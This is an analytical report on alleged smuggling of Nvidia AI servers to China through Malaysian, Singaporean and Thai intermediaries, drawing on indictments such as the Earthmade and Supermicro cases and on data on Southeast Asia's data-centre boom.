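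Earthmade looked like an ordinary small dealer. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that its website offered a wide range of Supermicro-based servers and one Dell model, and that it also appeared to resell Nvidia products. When CRN, which published the article, called the company, it reached a recorded greeting in which a man said "Greg".

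The indictment covers 2023 and 2024. Prosecutors allege that Lui gave American manufacturers false papers naming acceptable users in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, hired several freight forwarders to send the servers there, and worked with others to ship them on to China. Townhall's *San Gabriel Valley Tech Executive Arrested on Charges of Smuggling $300 Million* (2026) reprints the Justice Department's account of one transaction.

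In January 2024, Lui emailed a conspirator that a Malaysian transshipment company wanted 70 servers with restricted chips. He attached a compliance form indicating that the company knew US law restricted the servers' resale. Later that month he ordered 27 of them from a US manufacturer for about $7,614,000. The servers travelled from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur with a packing list that described them as containing export-controlled chips. In March a co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone on to a buyer in China. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* identifies the chips as H100s.

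The packing list was truthful, unlike the papers in the 2026 airport seizures, where senders declared servers as components. In early 2024, senders had little reason to disguise servers bound for Kuala Lumpur, because a sale to a Malaysian buyer needed no US licence. Lui's papers allegedly had to be false only about who would use the servers.

The Justice Department does not identify the Malaysian official who was sent the email or give a reason for the message. If prosecutors describe the email accurately, someone in the Malaysian government learned of a re-export of 27 servers to China sixteen months before Malaysia introduced its permit rule. The official may therefore have had no law to apply.

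Those 27 servers account for about 2.5 per cent of the hardware Lui allegedly smuggled. The larger sums came from Malaysia. Between January and October 2024, Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysia-based "shipment companies", according to the indictment. That would have paid for about 620 servers at the price of the January order, or fewer if Earthmade added a margin. Freight forwarders normally earn a fee for moving goods that others have bought, so these two were probably also acting as buyers or passing on a customer's money. The department does not name either company.

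An FBI official said in the announcement that Lui had sold technology to "the Chinese government". In the transaction described in detail, the customer is identified only as a buyer in China, so the public evidence for a government customer is weaker than the official's statement suggests.

### What 27 servers could earn

The January order works out at $282,000 a server. Epoch AI writes that smuggled hardware could sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and it gives figures for two deals. A dealer named Leslie Zhou handled about 2,000 chips that cost $50 million and sold for $103 million, slightly more than double. Another dealer, called Mike, handled 4,800 chips that cost $180 million and sold for $230 million, a markup of 28 per cent.

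The table applies these markups to Earthmade's 27 servers. It also includes the $400,000 that the Chinese appliance company agreed to pay William for each of its servers, which had H100 chips too.

| Resale price | Per server | All 27 servers | Gain over purchase price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 times purchase price | $360,000 | $9.7 million | $2.1 million |
| The appliance company's price | $400,000 | $10.8 million | $3.2 million |
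| 1.5 times | $423,000 | $11.4 million | $3.8 million |
| 2 times | $564,000 | $15.2 million | $7.6 million |

Transport and interest would take only about $170,000 of this, which covers two flights for all 27 servers and two months' interest on the purchase at 8 per cent a year. The rest would pay the middlemen for finding each other and for the risk of going to prison or of customs seizing a load.

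These figures are calculated, not taken from Earthmade's accounts. Prosecutors have not published what the Chinese buyer paid or how the participants shared the money. Some of them may have earned very little. The student who carried six chips through Singapore got $600, or $100 a chip, while Epoch AI's range implies a markup of $17,600 to $35,250 per chip on one of Earthmade's eight-chip servers.

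The price gap exists because US controls keep lawful supply out of China, and it changes when the controls change. In April 2025 Washington restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than a billion dollars' worth of AI chips over the following three months. When Washington lifted the restriction in July, demand for smuggled chips at first appeared to fall. Late in 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, the H100's successor, to China if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. A large lawful supply of H200s would make it hard to charge double for an H100 server.

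American penalties can look small beside these gains. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison, but *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national in June 2026 to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips to China. This one case is weak evidence of how a court would punish the organiser of a much larger scheme, and courts can also order defendants to forfeit money and goods.

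### ALX Solutions

ALX Solutions was based in El Monte, a few miles from Earthmade. According to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, its owners founded it shortly after the United States began to require licences for advanced chips. Agents arrested Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang in August 2025. Prosecutors accused them of exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China without a licence between October 2022 and July 2025.

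Investigators compared export records with company websites and business records. They identified a shipment in December 2024 and at least 20 earlier ones, all to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. None of these companies had paid ALX for the goods. The money came from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China, including a $1 million payment in January 2024.

This mismatch between recipient and payer is stronger evidence than the destination alone. Many honest exporters send electronics to a forwarder in Singapore, which may hold them for a customer nearby, but they are not usually paid by an unrelated company in China. A customs officer in Kuala Lumpur sees the recipient's name but not the seller's bank statements, so the mismatch that exposed ALX was visible only in the United States.

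Prosecutors allege that the December 2024 shipment also carried a false label and contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. Agents searched the office, seized the defendants' phones and found messages about sending controlled chips to China through Malaysia. Epoch AI puts the total at about 1,600 chips, which would be fewer than 80 a shipment on average, or enough for about ten servers. A single consignment would have looked like a small company's sale of a modest amount of computer equipment.

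### A Florida property company

In November 2025 federal prosecutors in Florida charged two US citizens and two Chinese nationals with conspiring to send Nvidia chips to China, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. The alleged front was Janford Realtor, a Tampa company owned by two of the defendants, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li. Prosecutors say the company never took part in a property deal, according to WCBM's *Four Charged in US–China Scheme to Illegally Export Advanced NVIDIA AI Chips*. They allege that from September 2023 the group used it to buy chips and export them through Malaysia and Thailand.

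A careful seller would have asked why a property company wanted AI chips, but prosecutors say the supplier was part of the conspiracy. Brian Raymond, a US citizen from Alabama, owned a technology distributor that Fortune (2025), citing the indictment, describes as licensed to sell Nvidia chips. If the allegation is true, the front company only had to provide a buyer's name for the paperwork. Nvidia and the server makers rely on customer checks that work only if the company doing them is honest.

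The quantities were small. Fortune reports that the group shipped 400 A100 chips between October 2024 and January 2025. Epoch AI counts these as equivalent to 126 H100s, fewer than the 27 Earthmade servers would have held. The government is also seeking forfeiture of 50 H200 chips.

In another case from the same period, the Houston company Hao Global and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty to smuggling, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. The Wire China, citing court documents, reports that their first transaction was a $10.8 million order to the computer maker Lenovo in October 2024 for 60 boards, each for up to eight H100 chips. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the chips were for a user in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen.

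Lenovo thus had no declared export to examine. In November, a logistics company collected the boards from Lenovo's warehouse in North Carolina, took them to New York, and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong. The shipment did not need a front company in Singapore. Based on the plea agreement, Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100 chips from Hao Global that probably reached China.

In all four of these cases, including Hao Global's, the company that bought from the manufacturer or distributor was American. Southeast Asia provided companies to receive the goods, transit points and, in Earthmade's case, the money. This pattern partly reflects whom American police can arrest. A Malaysian company that ordered servers from Taiwan in its own name, as Gigabyte's customer did, may never appear in an American indictment.

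### What makes a company "Chinese-linked"

Press reports often describe trading companies in Malaysia or Singapore as Chinese-linked. The label is informative only if it is based on evidence about who owns, runs or pays the company, or whom it supplies.

Ownership is easiest to check where company registers are open. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an investigative group that works from public records, found that a company called Etron Vietnam Technologies sent 24 A100 chips to Elb International in Hong Kong in two shipments, in July and October 2024. Elb is a subsidiary of Suzhou Etron Technologies, an electronics manufacturer listed in Shanghai, and the Vietnamese company's website also appeared to belong to the Chinese group. The investigators could show the link using only trade data and company registers, without knowing anything about the people involved. But these records don't identify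 the real owner when a local resident holds the shares for somebody else.

A company's directors can show who controls it if they also run a Chinese business. They are weaker evidence when the only local director is a nominee, supplied by a corporate services firm to meet a residence rule. Payments are better evidence about a particular deal, as they were for ALX, although the payer may itself be an intermediary. A confirmed customer in China, such as the one established by Hsu's guilty plea, is conclusive evidence for the goods concerned. Investigators usually identify the customer last, often from seized phones. Chinese ownership does not in itself break any rule, and many Chinese manufacturers and internet companies have genuine subsidiaries in Singapore.

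The evidence on who ultimately owns Megaspeed, the Singapore company under US investigation, is incomplete. C4ADS (2026) says only that its ultimate owners "may have ties" to China.

Ethnicity and surnames are not evidence of a link to China. About three quarters of Singapore's residents and nearly a quarter of Malaysia's citizens are of Chinese descent, so Chinese names are common on company registers there. The US ownership rule is based on the location of headquarters, not on descent.

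Prosecutors have charged people from several countries. Two of the three defendants in the Georgia case are US citizens, according to the Justice Department, and so are Raymond and Ho in Florida. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* lists one US citizen and two citizens of Taiwan in the Supermicro case. Others, including Geng and Yang, are Chinese nationals. A seller that checked buyers with Chinese names more closely would have overlooked English and Kelly, who allegedly ordered more than a thousand servers.

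### Why Singapore and Malaysia have so many middlemen

Setting up a company in Singapore or Malaysia is quick. Singapore charges S$315, accepts applications online and often approves them within a day. A single foreign shareholder may own the whole company, but at least one director must live in the country. Malaysia charges RM1,000 and also requires a resident director. Corporate services firms supply an address, a company secretary and, for owners who live abroad, a nominee director. Singapore tightened its rules on nominees in 2025.

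Until November 2026, a Malaysian or Singaporean company with no Chinese parent could order controlled servers without a US licence, while a company in Hong Kong could not. A local person who agreed to hold the shares could make a company appear to have no Chinese parent. Cheap registration alone explains little, because a company is almost as easy to form in Hong Kong or in most American states, where ALX and Janford Realtor were registered.

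Opening a bank account takes longer than registering a company. Banks in Singapore and Malaysia handle large volumes of US dollars, and Chinese state banks have branches there that settle payments in yuan. A trading company can collect money from a customer in Shenzhen and pay a supplier in California, as thousands of ordinary importers do. Singapore's banks became more careful with foreign-owned companies after police uncovered a money-laundering case worth about S$3 billion in 2023. Even so, two Malaysia-based companies allegedly sent Earthmade an average of more than $17 million a month for ten months.

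Language also helps. Contracts in Singapore are in English, and most American suppliers deal with Asian customers in English. Many business people in Singapore and Malaysia also speak Mandarin, and Cantonese, the main language of Hong Kong and much of neighbouring Guangdong, is common in Kuala Lumpur. A broker who can negotiate with both Californian suppliers and Shenzhen buyers without an interpreter can keep the number of people who know about a deal small.

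These skills grew out of a long history of trade with China. Merchants from Fujian and Guangdong, in southern China, settled in Singapore, Penang and Malacca generations before the region made computers, and Singapore and Hong Kong prospered as free ports that passed goods between China and the rest of the world. China has been Malaysia's largest trading partner since 2009. Electronics now make up a large part of this trade, and forwarders in Kuala Lumpur and Singapore have partner offices in Hong Kong and Shenzhen that clear their cargo every day. Almost all of this trade is lawful. A diverter can hire the same companies at the usual rates and may not have to tell them anything unusual.

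The public record does not show how much this advantage matters. American prosecutors have described the American side of these schemes in detail and the Southeast Asian side in only a few sentences. The documented cases show that forwarders in Malaysia and Singapore received the goods, but not how the smugglers found those forwarders. The Los Angeles area also has many Mandarin speakers, electronics dealers and freight companies that serve China, which may help explain why Earthmade and ALX both started there.

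### Fifty shipments in the trade data

Researchers can also look for this trade in customs records, without waiting for arrests. Data companies sell these records from some countries, and each record may give the exporter, the importer, the value and the sender's description of the goods. C4ADS worked with such data from 2024, when it helped the New York Times investigate banned chips in China. It found a Vietnamese company that appeared to be importing servers from Taiwan. The records marked the servers as containing restricted Nvidia chips.

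For its September 2026 study, C4ADS combined Southeast Asian trade data with Chinese government records and corporate data. It searched the records for explicit mentions of chips and found 50 export shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

The fifty shipments averaged $268,000 each, slightly less than Earthmade paid for one server. The alleged Earthmade scheme was more than twenty times larger than all fifty combined. C4ADS writes that its findings "almost certainly understate the true volume of diverted chips".

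The search method explains much of the difference. It finds a shipment only when the sender has described the chips well enough to identify them, so it would have missed the misdeclared servers at Kuala Lumpur airport. Import and export records may also leave out goods that change planes in a free zone. Which countries appear in the result depends partly on where detailed records are for sale. Singapore's absence is probably a gap in the data, since a shipment passed through there on its way to Hong Kong, according to court papers in the Hao Global case.

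Senders who named the chips may have seen no reason to hide them, since Malaysia had no permit rule for most of the period and a clerk in Vietnam or India may not have known about American re-export law. Some shipments could also be returns or transfers within a corporate group, like Etron's, though such transfers can still break US rules.

The United States had required a licence for advanced chips going to Vietnam since November 2023, yet some shipments in the study still went on to China through Vietnamese companies. The records do not show whether the chips reached Vietnam before that date, or afterwards with or without a licence. Customs data can identify companies for investigators to question, but they cannot replace a seller's records of how each machine got to Vietnam.

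## The data-centre boom in Johor and Singapore

A Malaysian company that orders a thousand AI servers can plausibly say it is equipping a data centre, and often it is. Johor's data-centre capacity grew from 94 megawatts in 2023 to 1,110 megawatts by mid-2026. Chinese companies rent a large part of the region's capacity, which the industry regarded as lawful until November 2026. The boom also gave people diverting servers a cover story that sellers found hard to disprove.

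### How the corridor came about

Singapore stopped approving large new data centres in 2019. The island has little spare land and imports nearly all its energy, and by 2020 data centres used about 7 per cent of its electricity. AMRO, which monitors East and Southeast Asian economies, reports in *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026) that the ban lasted until 2022 and helped push investment into Johor.

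Singapore then slowly began allowing new data centres again. In 2023 it awarded 80 megawatts to four bidders, among them the Chinese operator GDS and a consortium that included ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In 2024 it promised at least 300 megawatts more. A single campus in Johor now has more capacity than the two amounts combined. Singapore also sets sustainability conditions. AMRO thinks some smaller operators can afford to meet them more easily than hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies.

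A causeway about a kilometre long joins Singapore to Johor Bahru, the state capital, so engineers from Singapore can cross the strait for urgent repairs. Johor had land, and Malaysia had the lowest average electricity price among the five Southeast Asian economies that AMRO compares. It also had spare generating capacity, plentiful water and few earthquakes. Singapore's many undersea cables were close enough for Johor to use cheaply. Light takes about five microseconds to travel a kilometre through fibre, so 50 kilometres of fibre between a data centre and a Singapore landing station adds only about half a millisecond to a round trip.

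Malaysia offered tax breaks as well. A new company that provides digital infrastructure can choose between a tax allowance of 60 or 100 per cent of its capital spending and a reduced tax rate of 10 or 15 per cent. In January 2025 Malaysia and Singapore signed an agreement on the Johor-Singapore Special Economic Zone, which aims to improve connections and make it easier to do business across the border. The boom started before that agreement. AMRO estimates that Johor's data-centre capacity grew from almost nothing in 2020 to about 400 megawatts in 2024.

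### How much capacity there is

The industry measures data centres by the electricity they can supply to computing equipment, excluding cooling. *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction* (Yaacob, 2026) reports figures for Johor from the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield. *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports a far larger pipeline from Knight Frank, a competing consultancy. *Malaysia's data centre capacity to double to 2,055MW by 2026* (Ong) reports another set of figures, which a third consultancy, JLL, gave in April 2026.

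| Source, 2026 | Operating (MW) | Under construction (MW) | Further plans (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cushman & Wakefield, Johor, first half | 1,110 | 602 | 2,486 |
| Knight Frank, Johor, mid-year | 1,110 | 8,542 for the whole pipeline | Included in the pipeline |
| JLL, Johor Bahru, April | 850 | 1,800 | 2,700 |

The three firms broadly agree on existing capacity. Cushman & Wakefield reports growth of 24 per cent in the first half of 2026, which implies about 895 megawatts at the end of 2025, close to JLL's figure. The firms disagree about future capacity. Cushman & Wakefield counts a site as under construction only if work has started and the operator has announced when it will be ready, and counts capacity as planned only if an operator has committed to it and announced it. JLL and Knight Frank probably include earlier or less certain projects.

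Lowyat.NET's *27 Data Centre Projects Worth RM225.97 Billion Approved In Malaysia* reports that Malaysia's digital ministry told parliament a government task force had approved 27 projects worth about 55 billion dollars by July 2026. Sixteen were in Johor. Only one of the 27 was operating, so this official count must leave out most of the data centres that already serve customers.

Estimates for Singapore differ too. EdgeProp's *Johor leads Asia Pacific data centre pipeline* cites Knight Frank's figure of 1,118 megawatts, almost the same as Johor's. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions* gives about 1,600 megawatts across more than 70 facilities. The larger figure may include power for cooling or data centres that companies run for themselves.

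Megawatts are also a poor measure of AI hardware, because many data centres mostly store files and run websites. Epoch AI has estimated the chips at one site in Johor from satellite images, company statements and the size of the cooling equipment. Its *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) puts the campus at 473 megawatts and the combined computing power of its chips at about that of 584,000 Nvidia H100s.

### Who builds and who rents

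Most data centres in Southeast Asia are colocation sites, where an operator provides the building, power and cooling, and tenants bring their own servers. The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* reports an estimate by the French investment bank Natixis that companies built only 16 per cent of the region's data centres for themselves, compared with 48 per cent in the United States.

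DayOne and Bridge Data Centres are the leading operators in Johor. DayOne, based in Singapore, began as the overseas arm of GDS. Bridge, backed by the American investment firm Bain Capital, once belonged to the same group as Chindata, a Chinese operator whose main customer was ByteDance. An earlier Knight Frank survey, reported in w.media's *Johor data centers 99% taken up*, found that the two managed 58 per cent of Johor's completed capacity. Both used Chinese supply chains to build cheaply and quickly for Chinese customers who wanted to move in soon.

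American companies are also large investors. Amazon and Oracle have each put 6 billion dollars into sites along the Strait of Malacca, and Microsoft and Google 2 billion each, according to *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026), a report by the Brazilian site iG. Google's parent, Alphabet, announced another 15 billion in early November 2026. China's Alibaba Cloud runs six data centres in Malaysia, three of them in Johor. It opened the newest on 19 November, the day the new US licence rule took effect. ZDATA, also Chinese, is building a site worth about RM8 billion in Gelang Patah, in southern Johor.

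GPU cloud companies, often called neoclouds, rent space for their servers from operators like DayOne. Investing News Network (2026) attributes much of the region's data-centre growth to these companies, whose clients include some that US controls bar from buying the chips. Neoclouds often borrow to buy their hardware. Natixis cites a cost model in which a cluster of B200 chips bought mostly with debt must be rented out about 80 per cent of the time to cover its monthly costs.

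With colocation, one company may own a building, another the servers and a third the work that runs on them. Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips at Nusajaya as unknown. It estimates that the campus had cost 9.1 billion dollars by January 2026, which must include the chips. According to The Business Times' *DayOne sets up Johor training hub, expands KL shared services centre*, DayOne had invested about RM14 billion, or 3.4 billion dollars, in all of Malaysia by February, so other companies probably paid for most of the hardware. A seller that confirms DayOne owns a building learns nothing about the tenant who ordered the servers.

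Tenants are hard to identify from outside. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026), a summary of the Natixis research, estimates that 32 per cent of operating capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China through its owner or tenants. The share is above 45 per cent for Malaysia and Thailand and about 15 per cent for Singapore. If every unidentified tenant were Chinese, the overall share would be 63 per cent. Natixis ties DayOne and Bridge to China mainly through their customers, since ByteDance is reportedly the largest tenant of both.

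These estimates cover ordinary data centres as well as those with AI chips, and a link through an owner does not mean that Chinese companies use the computing. Bridge, for example, is hard to classify because it has an American backer and a Chinese main tenant. Clifford Kurz, an analyst at the credit rating agency S&P, said that Chinese companies lease many of the region's large data centres, according to Toyo Keizai's *"中国依存"が裏目に出た東南アジアのAIデータセンター*.

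### Why Chinese customers rent in the region

Chinese AI developers cannot lawfully buy enough Nvidia chips at home, so they rent them abroad. Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Chinese companies trained more of their models offshore after Washington restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025. OODA Loop's *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* quotes a data-centre operator in Singapore as saying, "It's all legally compliant."

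According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Chinese companies could also have rented chips in the United States, but they probably preferred other countries because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily at home.

Southeast Asia also attracts Chinese companies because it is close to southern China, in nearly the same time zone, and has Mandarin-speaking staff and data-centre operators they already know from China. The region's governments welcomed both Chinese and American investors. Chinese internet companies have many users there, so some of the data centres they rent serve local TikTok viewers and online shoppers.

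Most customers send their data over the internet, but some have carried it in person. *Beyond the Matrix*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts a June 2025 Wall Street Journal investigation that found Chinese engineers taking hard drives of training data to Malaysian data centres and training models on the restricted chips there. CSIS describes the drives as smuggled, but the chips did not leave Malaysia.

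Renting chips that stay in Malaysia is not diversion. Even a rental that breaks the new US rule leaves the server in Johor, where an inspector can find it.

In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that about 75 per cent of China's overseas AI computing would be in Southeast Asia by the end of the year, according to The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule*. The institute expected overseas computing to make up about 24 per cent of the computing power available to China by then, and 31 per cent a year later, according to iG.

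The institute estimates, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews, that China had remote access to the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026, out of 4.6 million in all, and would have 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If three quarters of the 1 million were in Southeast Asia, the region would have about 750,000. Natixis, citing the same institute, puts the region's share at two thirds, or about 670,000.

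The institute itself says this computing power is difficult to measure, since cloud providers rarely name their customers and Chinese companies disclose very little. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a central estimate of only 2.8 million H100-equivalents for China's total, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The regional figure could also be too low. Nusajaya alone has about 584,000 H100-equivalents, and if Chinese companies use most of that campus, the forecast leaves little for the other sites in Johor, Thailand and Indonesia that serve them.

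Renting chips lawfully probably reduced demand for smuggled ones, because a company with a contract in Johor had less reason to pay a smuggler's markup. Renting was less useful to Chinese army units and state institutes that would not want to send their data abroad. It also depends on American policy, which can change in a week, whereas Washington would find it harder to cut off a server in Shenzhen.

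### Why large orders look ordinary

Nvidia's server with eight H100 chips draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so a 10-megawatt hall can power nearly a thousand. The 750 servers that Tommy Shad English allegedly ordered in the name of a Thai company would have needed less than 8 megawatts, under 1 per cent of the capacity now operating in Johor. The first two buildings that Epoch AI counts at Nusajaya held the equivalent of 34,000 H100s, or more than 4,000 such servers.

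Neither a buyer's age nor the size of its order is a clear warning sign. Malaysia's trade ministry tells exporters to be suspicious of large orders from newly established companies, but Johor had hardly any data centres in 2020, and many honest GPU cloud companies are only a few years old. A diverter can pass for one of them if its registration papers, website and business plan look similar.

Sellers also have limited time to check buyers. Goldman Sachs reports that neoclouds and other new AI customers can sign data-centre contracts in six weeks, while traditional hyperscalers take four to six months. A neocloud that has signed a lease and borrowed money wants its servers quickly, and a server maker that spends two months vetting it may lose the order to a competitor. Sellers are under less pressure when chips are scarce, because a seller with more customers than machines can refuse one without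 losing sales.

Servers often ship before the building is ready for them. The history of Nusajaya, as Epoch AI reconstructs it, shows how long a site can remain unfinished:

| Date | What Epoch AI found | Operating capacity |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Land clearing began | None |
| December 2024 | Two buildings operating | 50 MW |
| January 2026 | Four more operating, four still unfinished | 240 MW |
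| April 2026 | The last four mostly complete | 240 MW |
| October 2026 | All ten operating | 473 MW |

Epoch AI assumes that the last four buildings needed three months for finishing work after April and another three to reach full capacity. Buyers had to order the hardware for those buildings well before they opened, and some of it may have been kept in storage.

Khaleej Times' *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) cites a JLL estimate that 57 per cent of data-centre projects worldwide ran at least three months late in 2025, partly because of grid connections, missing equipment and objections from residents. Johor has all these problems. Residents have protested against ZDATA's site, and the state has banned two kinds of data centre that use very large amounts of water. By December 2024, operators across Malaysia had applied for more than 11,000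 megawatts of electricity, about 40 per cent of Peninsular Malaysia's generating capacity.

An inspector who finds 500 boxed servers in a Johor warehouse therefore learns little from the boxes alone about where they will end up. The owner may truthfully say that the data centre is behind schedule, but someone planning to send the servers to China could give the same explanation and use the delay to arrange a flight.

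The excuse that a data hall is late becomes less believable the longer the servers stay in storage. Interest of about 90 dollars a day on each server adds up to about 8 million dollars for a thousand servers over three months, not counting lost rental income. An honest owner can usually name the late hall and show a lease for it. Johor's vacancy rate is 0.7 per cent, so a newcomer without a lease cannot easily find space afterwards.

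Electricity use could provide another check, because a thousand running servers need about 10 megawatts regardless of their paperwork. Cushman & Wakefield reports that operators in Johor now have to meet minimum power-use requirements, which makes it expensive to leave halls empty. But a power company normally bills the operator of a shared building, so its meter would not show which tenant's servers were missing. A tenant that had not yet moved in would use no power whether or not its servers were missing.

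### The newer booms in Thailand and Indonesia

Thailand had 859 megawatts of data-centre capacity under construction in the first half of 2026, against 1,039 in Malaysia, according to Cushman & Wakefield. More than 60 data centres operate in Thailand and about 30 are under construction, according to The Thaiger. In May 2026 the country's Board of Investment approved three projects worth 913 billion baht, more than the 728 billion baht total for all the data-centre applications it received in 2025.

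Bangkok has far more empty data-centre space than Johor. Knight Frank puts colocation vacancy at 23.3 per cent in Bangkok and 20.5 per cent in Jakarta. A company with no real customers can rent a hall more easily in Bangkok, so a lease or an address there is weaker evidence that it intends to use its servers. But an owner in Bangkok has less reason to say that its servers are in a warehouse because no building is ready. Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War* reports that in May 2026 US authorities publicly named a Bangkok company with ties to Thailand's national AI programme, alleging that it had helped divert billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia-powered servers to Chinese companies including Alibaba.

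Indonesia has been slower to attract large projects. AMRO points out that investors there must deal with several authorities, while Malaysia and Singapore offer a single approval route, and that delays in tax exemptions discourage them. Cushman & Wakefield sees Indonesia and Thailand taking overflow demand while the more advanced AI sites go to Malaysia. Chinese cloud companies and operators are expanding in all three countries, according to Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026), so the same cover is becoming available in more places.

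### Real buildings and the governments' interests

Most of the capacity that the consultancies count as operating is real. Satellites can photograph the buildings and their cooling equipment, and Johor's low vacancy rate shows that tenants have taken nearly all the space on offer. The Nusajaya campus alone has an estimated computing power almost equal to that of all the hardware smuggled into China by the end of 2025, which Epoch AI puts at a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If smugglers only passed hardware through the region, it would not need hundreds of megawatts of power and cooling.

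Malaysia also earns more from servers that stay. AMRO estimates that about 30 per cent of the value added from building and equipping a data centre goes to the domestic economy, because most of the equipment comes from abroad. For running costs the share is about 70 per cent, mainly rent and utilities. If a server leaves for Shenzhen after two days in a warehouse, a forwarder and perhaps a broker earn fees, but Malaysia sells no electricity to run it.

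Hsiao (2026), in *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion*, reports that banks have lent or committed about $7 billion for DayOne's expansion in Johor. DayOne plans to spend RM67 billion in Malaysia over the two years from February 2026. Southeast Asian banks are the largest identified lenders to the region's data centres, so a loss of chip supplies would hurt them as well as the operators.

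Jobs are a weaker reason. The digital ministry expects its 27 approved projects to create 4,053 jobs, or about one for every RM56 million invested. Many Malaysians also worry about the demand for power. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie forecasts that data centres could use about 40 per cent of Johor's electricity by 2035 (Hsiao, 2026, *Johor's power grid faces mounting strain as data centre pipeline expands*).

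Ministers say they want to protect this business by keeping Washington's trust. Johari Abdul Ghani, the Malaysian trade minister, said that firms hoping to remain in the market have to comply with Washington's rules, and Singapore plans to negotiate trusted access to advanced chips for its companies. Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, promised to examine data centres that import high-end chips and act against any that re-export them. These promises all came after the US required licences for the three countries. Before that, Malaysia kept no list of who imported Nvidia's chips, and stricter questions might have driven away Chinese tenants as well as smugglers.

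## Servers bought for data centres and not found there

Two buyers in Southeast Asia ordered about $7 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and 2025, saying it was for data centres in the region. US prosecutors allege that one of them, a customer of the server maker Supermicro, sent servers on to China and showed inspectors imitation servers. The other, Megaspeed, imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia reported to Washington. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors had announced no charges against it by the end of November 2026.

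### The Supermicro case

The three men charged in March 2026 all worked for or with Supermicro. They are Yih-Shyan Liaw, the co-founder; Ting-Wei Sun, the contractor; and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office, who is a fugitive. Their customer is identified in the indictment as Company-1. According to the Justice Department, Liaw and Chang told Company-1's executives what to order. Supermicro's compliance staff had to approve the sales, so the men and the executives allegedly produced false records stating that Company-1 would run the servers itself.

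Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They give no figure for the rest, though press reports often treat the whole $2.5 billion as smuggled. Earthmade paid $282,000 for a server, and the Chinese appliance company agreed to pay $400,000. At those prices, $510 million would buy 1,300 to 1,800 servers with 10,000 to 14,500 chips. Researchers who simulated this kind of diversion in 2023 got a median result of 18,000 chips a year. Company-1 allegedly moved more than half that number in about three weeks.

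The Bangkok company that US authorities accused in May 2026 of supplying Alibaba and others is OBON, according to HeadTopics' *Thai-based OBON Corp. Suspected of Smuggling Super Micro Servers to China*, a digest of press coverage. OBON's chief executive denied any involvement. Alibaba has denied receiving banned hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. In May 2024, OBON announced a plan to install Supermicro servers for Siam AI Cloud, which later became an official Nvidia partner. A supplier that looked up OBON would have found a public project that matched its orders.

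Supermicro's compliance team became suspicious as Company-1's purchases grew, and it put holds on shipments and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the court papers. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to remove the holds. Chang allegedly helped Company-1's executives control who got access during audits and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. He also allegedly helped produce false leases, which suggested that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. The compliance team was right to check this, but it relied on evidence from the customer.

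In August 2025 Supermicro audited a warehouse that Company-1 rented. Prosecutors say the auditors saw dummy servers, non-working replicas of machines that had already gone to China. The US Commerce Department arranged its own inspection for December 2025. Beforehand, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked some of the same dummies, used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers so they could move them, and repacked the dummies in Supermicro's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them. During the visit, Sun allegedly made false statements to a Commerce officer.

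Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, and a judge is due to sentence him in September 2027. His plea makes the account of the staged warehouse much more credible but does not establish what Liaw knew. The court had set Liaw's trial for 2 November. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* reported later that month that prosecutors had not yet proved their allegations in court.

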